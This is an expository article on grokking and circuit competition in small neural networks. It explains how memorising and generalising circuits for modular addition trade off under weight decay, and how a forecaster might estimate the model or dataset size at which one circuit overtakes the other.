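# Predicting the model size at which one neural circuit overtakes another

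## Two circuits for one task, and what it means for one to overtake the other

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step. Two networks can give the same answers on a task but compute them in different ways. Interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a trained network performs, and they often start with small models because people can analyse those by hand. Anyone who finds a mechanism in a small model then has to ask at what size, if any, a different mechanism will do the same job.

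Language models already supply a case. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied how 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They compared two kinds of attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it; function-vector heads carry a compact code for the task. In the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did no more damage than disabling heads at random. Someone who had studied only the smallest model would have credited induction heads with far too much in the large ones. (Size is only part of that story: Yin and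 Steinhardt put most of their disagreement with earlier work down to a different yardstick for learning from context.)

### Circuits, logits and the two pressures of training

A circuit is an internal mechanism of a network that turns inputs into outputs for some task. Its outputs are logits, one score for each possible answer, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. Training lowers the loss, which here is the cross-entropy. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the training examples. With 113 possible answers and all logits equal, the loss is ln 113, or about 4.73. If the right answer's logit exceeds each of the others by 10, the loss is about 0.005, and if it exceeds them by 20, the loss is about 0.0000002. Because the loss never reaches zero, larger logits can always reduce it further, and the simplest way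 to get them is to make the parameters larger.

Weight decay pushes the other way. It is a training penalty on the parameter norm, the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training minimises as

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

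where α sets the strength of the penalty. If two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, the one that produces a large logit from a small norm, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one, has the advantage under this sum.

### Addition modulo 113

The standard test bed is addition that wraps around at 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17. Researchers train a network on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and test it on the rest. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used 30% of the pairs, or about 3,830, for training in its main experiment.

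One solution is a lookup table: a memorising circuit that stores the answer to every training pair. On an unseen pair it does no better than chance, about one in 113. (Some memorising circuits do slightly better, because they treat 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 as the same entry.)

Nanda and colleagues analysed a trained one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, and found a different solution. The network represents the number a as a rotation of a dial with 113 marks. The angle is 2πka/113, for some whole number k, and the network stores its sine and cosine. The middle layers combine the values for a and b through the identities for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), which gives the rotation for a + b. For each candidate answer c, the output layer in effect turns the dial back by the rotation for c and computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is right.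 With k = 1 alone, the right answer would be hard to distinguish from its neighbours, which score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one too high scores about −2.

This trigonometric algorithm is a generalising circuit because it computes a rule that also works on pairs the network never saw. The evidence that the network relied on it is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components of the logits at those frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

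### Grokking

Networks trained on tasks like this often learn the lookup table first and the rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this phenomenon in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, accuracy on the training half of the data was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, while accuracy on unseen pairs took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Networks took longer to generalise when they had less training data. On a related task, when the training set held 25–30% of all examples, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

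Accuracy jumps suddenly even though the network changes gradually inside. Nanda and colleagues found that their network memorised until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It then built the trigonometric circuit until about epoch 9,400, with almost no visible effect on unseen pairs, and lost the memorised answers by epoch 14,000. In a run that Varma and colleagues analysed, the network had fitted its training data by step 200. The rule's contribution to the correct logit passed the lookup table's at about step 1,500, but the network generalised well only from around step 6,000. Their way of splitting the logit tends to overstate the rule's contribution, so the true changeover may have come somewhat later. Even so, test accuracy is a late indicator of which circuit contributes more to the correct answer.

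Grokking also depends on training settings such as weight decay. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand tiny networks on a simpler task. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised the training data. With more, they grokked, and with more still, they learned the rule without memorising first. With too much, they learned nothing.

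Researchers still disagree about why the delay occurs, mostly over the role of the parameter norm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that generalising solutions have a moderate norm, and that a network starting above it generalises only after weight decay shrinks its weights. On that account, halving the weight decay doubles the delay. They also produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules by starting networks with oversized weights. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a lower norm at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs that had a real delay. But *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites networks that grokked without weight decay while their norm was rising, and concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a universal sign of it.

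One experiment partly reconciles the two camps. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the weight norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value throughout training. The networks grokked at every norm tested, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. By their fitted law, a 10% higher norm roughly doubles the time. The networks were small and had no normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals and alter the effect. The result still matters for forecasting, because a fixed training budget can end before a slow network groks, making it indistinguishable from one that never would.

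### Three meanings of "overtakes"

A takeover occurs when one circuit replaces another as the main source of a model's outputs. The crossover size is the parameter count at which the two circuits are evenly matched on a stated measure. Stating the measure is necessary because "overtakes" can refer to which circuit forms first, which one dominates when training stops, or which one would dominate after unlimited training.

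Which circuit forms first depends on how quickly each one forms. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular division. Among the networks able to learn the task, the smaller ones generalised without delay, while the larger ones memorised first. Increasing the model's size therefore made the lookup table form before the generalising circuit.

The state at the end of training can move in the opposite direction as the model grows. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained networks of different widths on addition modulo 113. With 3,000 training pairs, a network of width 64 finished with almost perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. A network of width 32 finished with partial accuracy and needed about 4,000 pairs to match it. Here, increasing the model's size favoured the rule.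 The two set-ups differ in more than size, but their tasks are similar, so the results would seem contradictory to a reader who thought both described the same "takeover".

Nobody can observe unlimited training, so a claim about it is an inference about which mixture of circuits has the lowest total loss, plus an assumption that training would eventually reach that mixture. Even a long run can be misleading. In one network that Varma and colleagues trained on 1,532 pairs, test accuracy reached about 0.55 after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 1. The test loss went up again at 32 million epochs, and the researchers do not know why.

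The invented figures below show how the three meanings can give three different crossover sizes for the same pair of circuits and the same training set. Training stops at epoch 20,000.

| Parameters | Formed first | Last change of lead | Ahead at epoch 20,000 | Ahead after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | rule (epoch 500, lookup 900) | to lookup, epoch 5,000 | lookup | lookup |
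| 100,000 | lookup (epoch 300, rule 400) | none | lookup | lookup |
| 200,000 | lookup (epoch 150, rule 350) | to rule, epoch 70,000 | lookup | rule |
| 400,000 | lookup (epoch 80, rule 300) | to rule, epoch 9,000 | rule | rule |

Judged by which circuit forms first, the lookup table overtakes the rule between 50,000 and 100,000 parameters. Judged by which is ahead after unlimited training, the rule overtakes the lookup table between 100,000 and 200,000. At the actual end of training, the rule moves ahead between 200,000 and 400,000, but that range depends partly on the training budget. If training ran to epoch 100,000, the crossover would drop to between 100,000 and 200,000. Pearce and colleagues observed the pattern in the top row, where the network learns the rule and then abandons it, in a small model trained without weight decay. They also found settings under which a network generalises,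 goes back to memorising and then generalises again.

The state at the end of training matters most to someone who wants to know whether a finding about a fully trained small model will hold in a fully trained large one. The other two meanings are useful mainly because they are easier to determine. Formation times can be measured in short training runs, and comparing the circuits' efficiencies gives the long-run winner, at least in theory. A forecast based on either one needs a further argument to connect it to the model that people use.

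### Parameters and capacity

Model size means the number of parameters. Memorisation capacity means the most information a model can store, and it has to be measured separately. The usual method is to train the model on random data, which contain no rule to learn, and see how much it retains. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random token sequences and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Song and Ye gave their small transformers random labels and found 0.785 bits per parameter. Huang and colleagues measured capacity in examples instead of bits. They assigned random answers to all 12,769 input pairs and recorded how many a network of each width could reproduce.

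Capacity can also change while the parameter count stays fixed. Morris and colleagues found that storing each parameter at double the numerical precision raised average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The training set of Nanda and colleagues has about 3,830 answers, each of which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to specify, or about 26,000 bits in all. A network needs roughly 33,000 parameters to store them at Song and Ye's rate, and about 7,300 at the rate for GPT-type models. These are rough guides, because neither group measured this network. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 parameters, so at either rate it had room for the whole lookup table several times over, yet it still ended up with the rule. Song and Ye also found that some of their networks generalised immediately despite having more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. Capacity limits which circuits are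 possible at a given size, but it does not by itself determine which one training will produce.

### The forecaster's steps

Nanda and colleagues could watch the trigonometric circuit grow, but they wrote that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen. An attempt to predict the model size at which one circuit overtakes another has five steps.

1. Name the competitors. The lookup table and the rule make a convenient pair, but there may be more than two candidates. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two distinct generalising algorithms for modular addition, with sharp switches between them as a network's width and its use of attention vary. The title of a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), proposes one algorithm at a more abstract level. Whether a switch counts as a takeover depends on how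 finely the forecaster divides circuits into kinds.

2. Measure each competitor alone. Random labels isolate memorisation well. Isolating the rule is harder, because a network that learns from real data can memorise along the way, and Song and Ye concede that their generalisation times may include some of this.

3. Find where the competitors match on the chosen measure. This could be the model size at which they take equally long to learn, or the number of training examples at which they are equally efficient, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

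4. Model how the match point moves with size. One match at one size gives a single point, and a forecast needs a curve through several.

5. Test the curve on cases that played no part in fitting it, ideally on larger models. Song and Ye held out larger primes, which also mean larger datasets. Curves fitted on primes up to 139 implied that beyond a prime of about 168 no network of any size would grok consistently. At 193, 197 and 199 none of the sizes they tried did, but they found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191.

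## Measuring how efficient each circuit is

After naming two competing circuits, a forecaster needs to measure each one separately. Varma and colleagues measured circuit efficiency, which is how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm, and used it to build a theory of grokking. The theory predicts which circuit has the advantage after long training, but it is much less precise about how long that training must be.

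### Why weight decay favours the efficient circuit

When a circuit already gets every training example right, training settles where the reduction in loss from larger logits balances the weight-decay penalty on the parameter norm.

When one network contains two such circuits, their logits add. If both give the same answers on the training examples, the cross-entropy depends only on the total, so training can shift a little logit from one circuit to the other without changing it. But the penalty falls when logit moves to the circuit that produces it with a smaller norm. The total loss can therefore keep falling long after the network has fitted its training data, and the network's behaviour on new inputs changes as this happens.

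To compare the efficiency of two circuits, Varma and colleagues scale them to the same average logit and compare their norms. P_G is the generalising circuit's norm at that common scale, and P_M is the memorising circuit's. The circuit with the smaller P is more efficient. Dividing logit by norm would not give each circuit a single value, because the two need not rise in proportion as the circuit grows.

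### Three conditions and a two-table simulation

Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions are jointly enough to produce grokking:

1. The task has both a circuit that generalises and a circuit that fits the training data without generalising.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit is slower to learn, so the memorising circuit leads early in training.

They checked this with about the smallest model that could contain all three. It has two fixed lookup tables. The generalising table gives a score of 1 to the right answer on every input. The memorising table does the same on training inputs, but on test inputs it gives 1 to a wrong answer. Training adjusts only a weight on each table, w_G and w_M. The right answer's logit is therefore w_G + w_M on a training input. On a test input, the right answer's logit is w_G and that wrong answer's is w_M.

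The tables have no parameters, so the model needs a rule for how a table's norm depends on its weight. Varma and colleagues took the rule from a simple type of network with κ layers, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Scaling the output by w therefore requires multiplying every parameter by w^(1/κ), so a table with weight w has norm w^(1/κ) × P.

Each weight is the product of two numbers that training adjusts, and their starting values control the speed of learning. One number starts at zero. The other starts at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the generalising table. Each number changes at a rate proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows learning. After the first training step, the generalising table's weight is only 1/40,000 of the memorising table's.

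With P_G = 1, P_M = 2, κ = 1.2 and 113 possible answers, the simulation groks. The generalising table has almost no weight until about step 2,500. It then grows and displaces the memorising table, the test loss drops, and the total norm falls. Varma and colleagues then removed two of the conditions in turn. When they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one (P_G = 4), it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they let both tables learn equally fast, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

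They did not simulate a task without a generalising circuit, but their formula for the test loss shows what would happen. With w_G fixed at zero, the cross-entropy on test inputs is ln(112 + e^w_M). As training increases w_M from 0 to 10, the loss rises from 4.73, the level of random guessing, to just over 10, because the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

The simulation shows that the three conditions can produce grokking in a model designed to contain them, but they may not be what causes it in a transformer, where training has to build the circuits as well as weight them. Varma and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat the simulation as a quantitative prediction.

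### Mixture or winner takes all

Whether the less efficient circuit disappears or only shrinks matters a lot to a forecaster, because the crossover is abrupt in the first case and gradual in the second. In the simulation, the outcome depends on κ, and a theorem in the paper's appendix shows how.

Take two circuits whose norms differ by 20%, so P_G = 1 and P_M = 1.2, and hold the total logit at 10. The cross-entropy is then fixed, and the best division is the one with the smallest penalty:

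w_G^(2/κ) × 1² + w_M^(2/κ) × 1.2², with w_G + w_M = 10

The strength of weight decay, α, multiplies both terms and so has no effect on the division.

With κ = 1.2 the exponent 2/κ is 5/3. Because it is above 1, each further unit of logit from a circuit costs more than the one before, and it pays to spread the load. At the best division, the last bit of logit costs the same from either circuit:

w_G^(2/3) = 1.44 × w_M^(2/3)

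This gives w_G/w_M = 1.44^1.5 = 1.728, so the rule supplies 6.3 of the 10 and the lookup table supplies 3.7. For any κ below 2, the ratio is (P_M/P_G) raised to the power 2κ/(2 − κ), which here is 1.2³.

With κ = 3 the exponent is 2/3, so each further unit of logit from a circuit adds a smaller penalty than the one before. The total penalty is now lowest when one circuit supplies the whole logit, and the rule supplies all 10 because it is more efficient. The rule also supplies the whole logit for every other κ of 2 or more.

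| Logit from rule | Logit from lookup table | Penalty, κ = 1.2 | Penalty, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 46.4 | 4.64 |
| 6.3 | 3.7 | 34.2 | 6.85 |
| 5 | 5 | 35.7 | 7.13 |
| 0 | 10 | 66.8 | 6.68 |

At κ = 1.2, more than a third of the logit on training inputs would come from memorisation, but test accuracy would not reveal this. On a test input, the right answer scores 6.3 and the lookup table's wrong answer scores 3.7, so the model gets every test input right, although it gives the right answer a probability of only about 79%.

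In the last column, if the lookup table starts with the whole logit, moving 0.1 of it to the rule raises the penalty from 6.68 to 6.85. Training that begins with a strong lookup table could therefore keep it, even though switching completely to the rule would lower the penalty. The theorem identifies the lowest total loss, but gradual training may not reach it.

The theory also doesn't determine which case real networks fall into. The limited evidence favours mixtures. When Varma and colleagues compared trained networks across dataset sizes, the ratio of the rule's logit to the lookup table's changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude, and a few networks ended with middling test accuracy (semi-grokking). But even among mixtures, the rule's share of the logit depends heavily on κ. The same 20% gap in norm gives the rule 63% of the logit at κ = 1.2 and 96% at κ = 1.8, so even perfect measurements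 of both norms would not be enough to predict how sharp the takeover should be.

### The measurement, step by step

The experiments used one-layer transformers with the same layer sizes as the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, again on addition modulo 113. Nobody understands the memorising algorithm well enough to measure its contribution directly in a network that contains both circuits, so Varma and colleagues trained networks that contain, as nearly as possible, only one.

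1. *Isolate memorisation.* Give the training pairs random answers, and count the entire norm at the end of training as the cost of memorising.

2. *Isolate generalisation.* Train on a large share of the real pairs, then check that the network really uses the rule. The check collects the logits for every combination of a, b and candidate answer, 113³ or about 1.44 million numbers, into one long vector. The trigonometric algorithm can only produce vectors built from 56 patterns, the functions cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for k from 1 to 56. A network passes if more than 95% of the vector's length lies in the space that those patterns span. (A random vector would have less than 1% of its length there.)

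3. *Vary the conditions.* Repeat both kinds of run with different dataset sizes, strengths of weight decay and random seeds, which set the network's initial parameters. Changing the weight decay is a way of getting networks with different norms, and so different logits, from the same data.

4. *Compare at a fixed logit.* For each run, record the correct answer's logit, the parameter norm and the dataset size. Sort the runs into six bands by logit, and within each band plot norm against dataset size.

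Memorising networks need a larger norm to produce the same logit when they have more examples to store, so their curves rise. The curves for generalising networks are flat.

Varma and colleagues had predicted both results from a short argument. If a network already answers a new training example correctly, the norm it needs for a given logit stays the same. If it gets the example wrong, fixing the error requires additional norm. A lookup table gets almost every new example wrong, so the norm it needs keeps growing as examples are added, while the norm the rule needs stays the same. The argument implies that with enough training examples the rule needs less norm than the lookup table for the same logit, provided the task has that many distinct inputs.

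The trend is clear, but individual runs vary widely around it. Memorising networks had a much wider range of norms than generalising ones, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Among the generalising networks, variation between seeds hid the basic relation between norm and logit, which is visible only when comparing runs with the same seed and dataset size. The proposed explanation is that many circuits implement the same algorithm with different efficiencies (the rule can use different sets of frequencies, for example), and that the random initialisation determines which one training finds. The efficiency measured from one network is therefore a single sample from a distribution, and a forecast needs enough seeds to estimate that distribution.

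The timing of the measurement also matters. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the logits of both circuits rose between steps 200 and 1,500 while the norm fell. The network was becoming more efficient, so an early measurement would have underestimated how efficient its circuits became.

### What random labels isolate

Random labels are an old tool, and Song and Ye use them to time memorisation. Using them instead to measure how efficiently a network memorises assumes that it stores random answers in the same way as real ones, and just as efficiently.

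One reason to doubt this for addition is that a network can store 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 as one entry when it memorises real sums. This fails with random labels because the two pairs then nearly always have different answers. If 30% of all pairs are in the training set, about 15% of the entries in a table of real sums would be redundant. Random labels should therefore somewhat understate how efficiently a network can memorise real sums, and the error should grow with the training fraction.

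According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that memorise the same random labels perfectly still give substantially different answers on unseen inputs, and may also learn real structure in the inputs. This is consistent with the wide scatter in Varma and colleagues' norms. It also means that "the memorising circuit" refers to a family of circuits.

### Which logit, and at what precision

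Fixing the correct answer's logit has a flaw that Varma and colleagues acknowledge when they describe their measures. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, so what matters is how far the correct answer is ahead. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, use a better quantity, the logit margin:

margin = correct logit − ln(sum of e^logit over all wrong answers)

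The loss on an example is exactly ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so two networks with the same margin on an example have the same loss on it.

Experiments by Barron and colleagues also reconcile a mismatch between the theory and the experiments of Varma and colleagues. The theory puts weight decay into the loss, but the experiments used AdamW, a standard training method that shrinks the weights directly and rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Barron and colleagues found that with weight decay, AdamW's margins level off near ln(1/ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero in the rescaling. This is about 18.4 at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. Near this plateau, AdamW behaves as if the loss contained an ordinary norm penalty of strength ε times the weight decay. The theory therefore still roughly holds, but anyone repeating the measurement should keep ε the same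 in every run, because ε affects the logits being compared.

Numerical precision can also spoil the measurement. In 32-bit arithmetic, the loss rounds to exactly zero once the margin passes about 16.6, which is below the plateau. Networks trained on addition modulo 31 with the standard 32-bit code had repeated spikes in loss and ended with an average margin of 13.0, compared with 17.9 with corrected code. Varma and colleagues avoided the problem by using 64-bit precision.

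### Is weight decay necessary?

In the theory, weight decay moves logit from one circuit to the other. Yet networks sometimes grok without it, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They reply that the explanation is correct but incomplete. Another pressure, such as gradient descent's tendency towards certain solutions (implicit regularisation), may favour the same circuit, and the speed of the takeover may depend on the sum of all such pressures. That would explain why grokking gets slower as weight decay weakens but does not always stop when there is none.

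Kaarel and Dmitry come to a similar view in their dialogue *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. Dmitry reports that in his experiments with Nina Rimsky, well-designed networks for modular addition often generalised without explicit regularisation, and that the optimiser and a high learning rate mattered more than he had expected. He would count implicit regularisation as part of what makes a circuit efficient. However, he uses "grokking" for any sudden generalisation, and most of these networks generalised before they had fitted half of the training data, so they provide little evidence about how a rule displaces a lookup table that is already in place.

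Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that networks trained without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors. The logits grow until rounding removes the training signal for the correct answers, and learning stops. One network, trained without weight decay on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, memorised those pairs but stayed at chance on the rest. When the researchers replaced the formula that converts logits into probabilities with one less prone to rounding errors, the network grokked, still without weight decay, while its weight norm rose substantially.

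Barron and colleagues kept the usual formula but fixed the rounding in it. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, again without weight decay, the standard code reached 61% accuracy on unseen pairs and then fell to 23%. With the fix, accuracy rose to 85%.

I think these two results are enough to conclude that weight decay is not necessary for grokking.

They do not change the efficiency measurements, because a rising total norm does not show which of two circuits produces more logit per unit of norm.

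Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) claim in *When Data Falls Short* that their experiments refute the link between grokking and weight decay or falling norms. Their evidence does not fully support this, because the networks that grokked with no weight decay and a rising norm were learning from a teacher network's output probabilities. The teacher had already grokked addition or subtraction with a different modulus, so its outputs carried information about the rule. Without a teacher, a network trained on 30% of the pairs with no weight decay had not grokked after 15,000 iterations.

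*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) uses a solvable model to show what can drive a takeover without weight decay. The predictor has one weak input that always reveals the right label and many noise inputs that reveal nothing about it. The noise weights adjust quickly and fit most of the training labels by coincidence. If there are fewer noise inputs than training examples, these weights cannot fit the labels exactly, and the remaining error slowly increases the weight on the weak input, so the predictor generalises late.

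In the same model, too much weight decay prevents generalisation. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and a signal of strength 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 kept test accuracy from ever reaching the 95% target, because a weak signal needs large weights to have any effect. In Varma and colleagues' terms, the generalising circuit is the inefficient one here, so weight decay works against it, much as in their simulation with P_G = 4.

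Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, found that the squared norm was 7.5 to 28.5 times larger just after a network memorised its data than after it grokked. On the sparse parity task, where the norm ended higher than it was at memorisation, none of 15 runs showed any delay. These results fit the efficiency account, but the evidence is indirect because the ratio compares whole networks at two moments in training rather than two circuits at the same logit.

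It also doesn't show the direction of causation. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that a smaller norm might help a network find the rule, or that finding the rule might allow the norm to shrink without loss of accuracy. Its experiments point to a third factor, the size of the training steps relative to the weights.

In networks trained with weight decay, forecasters can reasonably assume by default that the more efficient circuit wins. Without weight decay, that prediction depends on some other pressure favoring efficient circuits, and nobody has yet measured how strong that pressure is.

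### Constraints other than the norm

Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that the parameter norm is only one of the constraints on a network. Circuits may compete for limited space in the network's internal signals or interfere with one another, and the theory includes neither effect.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, tested whether grokking requires a penalty on the Euclidean norm of the weights. They trained networks on addition modulo 97 and replaced weight decay with other penalties. One was on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours having few non-zero weights, and another favoured low-rank weight matrices. Both produced grokking, and a weaker penalty meant a longer delay before the network generalised, as with weight decay. Under the absolute-value penalty, the Euclidean norm rose even as the network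 generalised.

A forecaster should therefore measure efficiency against the penalty used in training. The theorem behind the worked example partly accounts for the choice of penalty. The boundary between mixture and winner-takes-all is κ = 2 under weight decay and κ = 1 under a penalty on absolute values, so at κ = 1.2 two circuits would share the logit under weight decay but not under the absolute-value penalty.

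Normalisation layers, which large language models use throughout, raise a harder problem. Barron and colleagues note that enlarging the weights that feed such a layer just before the output leaves the logits unchanged and only makes each training step relatively smaller. A network could also shrink those weights and produce the same logits, so the norm they need for a given logit has no definite value. In their experiment on fixed weight norms, Truong and colleagues found that with normalisation, only the output layer's norm remained concentrated around one value at the moment of grokking. Measuring that layer alone might make the method usable, but Varma and colleagues' theory was not designed for this, and the measurement would miss most of the norm of a circuit that sits mostly in earlier layers.

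### Circuits that make mistakes

The definition of efficiency assumes that each circuit gets every training example right, but hardly any circuit in a language model does. One may help with spelling, another with grammar and another with arithmetic, and none could replace the others. Varma and colleagues expect the ideas of efficiency and learning speed to apply to language models too, but acknowledge that efficiency is less well defined there.

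A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Take a circuit that chooses between two answers and is right on 90% of the training examples, always with the same gap g between its two logits. Its average loss is

0.9 × ln(1 + e^(−g)) + 0.1 × ln(1 + e^g)

The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when g = ln 9, or about 2.2. At g = 10 it is 1.00, because the circuit gives very high probability to its wrong answers. Larger logits no longer always reduce the loss, so there is no common logit at which to compare this circuit with one that is right 99% of the time. Moving logit from one circuit to the other now changes the cross-entropy on every example where they disagree, so the penalty alone no longer decides the outcome.

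One could compare the norm each circuit needs to reach the same loss, but a circuit that is right 90% of the time can never get its loss below 0.33, however large its norm. Modular addition avoids such problems because its circuits fall into two clusters with nothing in between. Circuits in one cluster are learned quickly but need a large norm, while those in the other are learned slowly and need only a small one. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation relies on this gap.

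### Dataset size and model size

Varma and colleagues measured how efficiency depends on dataset size, but did not derive or measure how it depends on model size. Every network in their main experiments had the same dimensions, and in the simulation the experimenter chooses P_G and P_M. A wider network might store a lookup table at a lower norm, run the rule at a lower norm, or both, and the crossover would move only if one norm changed relative to the other. For a network of one size, the measurements show that the norm needed for memorisation rises with the number of examples while the norm needed for the rule stays flat, and they give the number of examples at which the two are equal.

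## Finding the dataset size at which the two circuits are matched

The critical dataset size, D_crit, is the number of training examples at which the lookup table's rising norm curve crosses the rule's flat one. Varma and colleagues expect the lookup table to start below the rule, because storing only four or five examples should take very little norm. At the crossing,

P_M(D_crit) = P_G

with both norms taken at the same logit. Above D_crit weight decay favours the rule, and below it the lookup table.

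Changing the strength of weight decay scales both penalties equally, so the theory predicts that it affects how soon a takeover happens but not the critical dataset size, D_crit. If an estimate of D_crit changes with weight decay, it probably also reflects the speed of learning.

Experiments by Truong and colleagues on a network without attention give some independent support for the flat curve, though the support is indirect because they did not hold the logit fixed. On addition modulo 59, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of all pairs. The norm rose with the modulus, from 42 at modulus 29 to 67 at modulus 97, so the flat curve has a different height for each task.

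### Reading the crossing off the curves

The most direct estimate uses the efficiency curves. It takes many training runs, but none has to continue until one circuit displaces the other. The result is a forecast of which circuit would be ahead after unlimited training.

Small errors in the norms can become large errors in the dataset size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lookup table needs a norm of 20 to store 500 examples and that this norm grows with the cube root of the number of examples. If the rule needs a norm of 25, the circuits match at 500 × (25/20)³, or about 980 examples. If the rule's norm is 10% lower or 10% higher, the match moves to about 710 or 1,300. The error is larger when the lookup table's norm grows more slowly with dataset size. The norms that Varma and colleagues measured also varied a lot between seeds.

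As a check, one can compute the crossing separately in each of their six logit bands. If both norms grow with the logit at the same rate, every band should give the same crossing. If the crossings differ, the task has no single critical dataset size, and the forecaster has to work out which logit the network will reach.

For addition modulo 113, Varma and colleagues put the typical critical size somewhat below 1,500 examples, or 12% of the 12,769 pairs.

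### Ungrokking

Another method starts with a network that has already learned the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset is below the critical size, the lookup table is now the more efficient circuit, and weight decay should gradually make it produce more of the logit. The network should then lose the rule, even though it is trained on no new examples. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect and named it ungrokking.

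One sweep used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494, each about 25% larger than the last, with ten seeds per size. Every network kept its perfect accuracy on the training examples. Accuracy on unseen pairs collapsed with the smallest subsets. It fell only partway at intermediate sizes, and some runs with 800 to 1,000 examples ended at about 0.7.

Varma and colleagues also plotted final test accuracy against subset size for a range of weight decays. Each curve fell sharply from high accuracy to almost zero, and the curves nearly coincided. The drop was also independent of weight decay on most of the other modular-arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried. They had predicted both the sharp drop and its independence from weight decay, so these results are strong evidence for the theory.

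Accuracy can drop sharply even if the mixture of circuits changes gradually. In the two-table simulation, the network gets a test input right whenever the rule's weight exceeds the lookup table's, so accuracy would shift abruptly at the point of equal efficiency. In a real network, the lookup table presumably interferes more on some inputs than on others, which would explain the narrow range of intermediate accuracies.

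Ungrokking takes fairly little compute. Each seed needs one run on the full data, which generalises easily, and then one continuation for each subset size. But there must be enough data for the network to learn the rule first. The method estimates which circuit wins in the long run when the network already has a good generalising circuit.

That head start can lower the estimate. Training on all the pairs may produce a more efficient version of the rule than a network would find from 1,000 of them. And if the circuits compete on a winner-takes-all basis, an established circuit can survive even where the other would have a lower total loss, so the rule can persist on a subset that favors the lookup table.

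### Training from scratch

A forecaster can also train a new network on each of several dataset sizes and look for the smallest size at which the network generalises. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) did this for addition modulo 113 with a one-layer transformer. With 2,000 examples, the network reached perfect test accuracy at about step 3,500. With 1,000 or 1,500, it memorised its training data within a few hundred steps but never reached 50% test accuracy.

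They also use the term "critical data size", but define it as the smallest number of examples at which a model fits its training data and reaches a chosen test accuracy. This definition does not involve efficiency, and the measured size depends on the training budget because they evaluate the network when training stops.

Varma and colleagues ran a much longer search, but to find semi-grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then, much later, improves only to middling test accuracy. The theory predicts this for evenly matched circuits only if training ends with a mixture of the two.

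The researchers trained networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size because networks at the critical size would take too long to generalise. They relied on variation between seeds to produce a few networks with an unusually inefficient rule or an unusually efficient lookup table. At least six of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end, including one with a test accuracy of 83%.

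Six cases are enough to show that evenly matched mixtures occur, but they are a poor basis for locating the critical size, because many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that training produced a more efficient version of the rule each time accuracy rose, and that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training.

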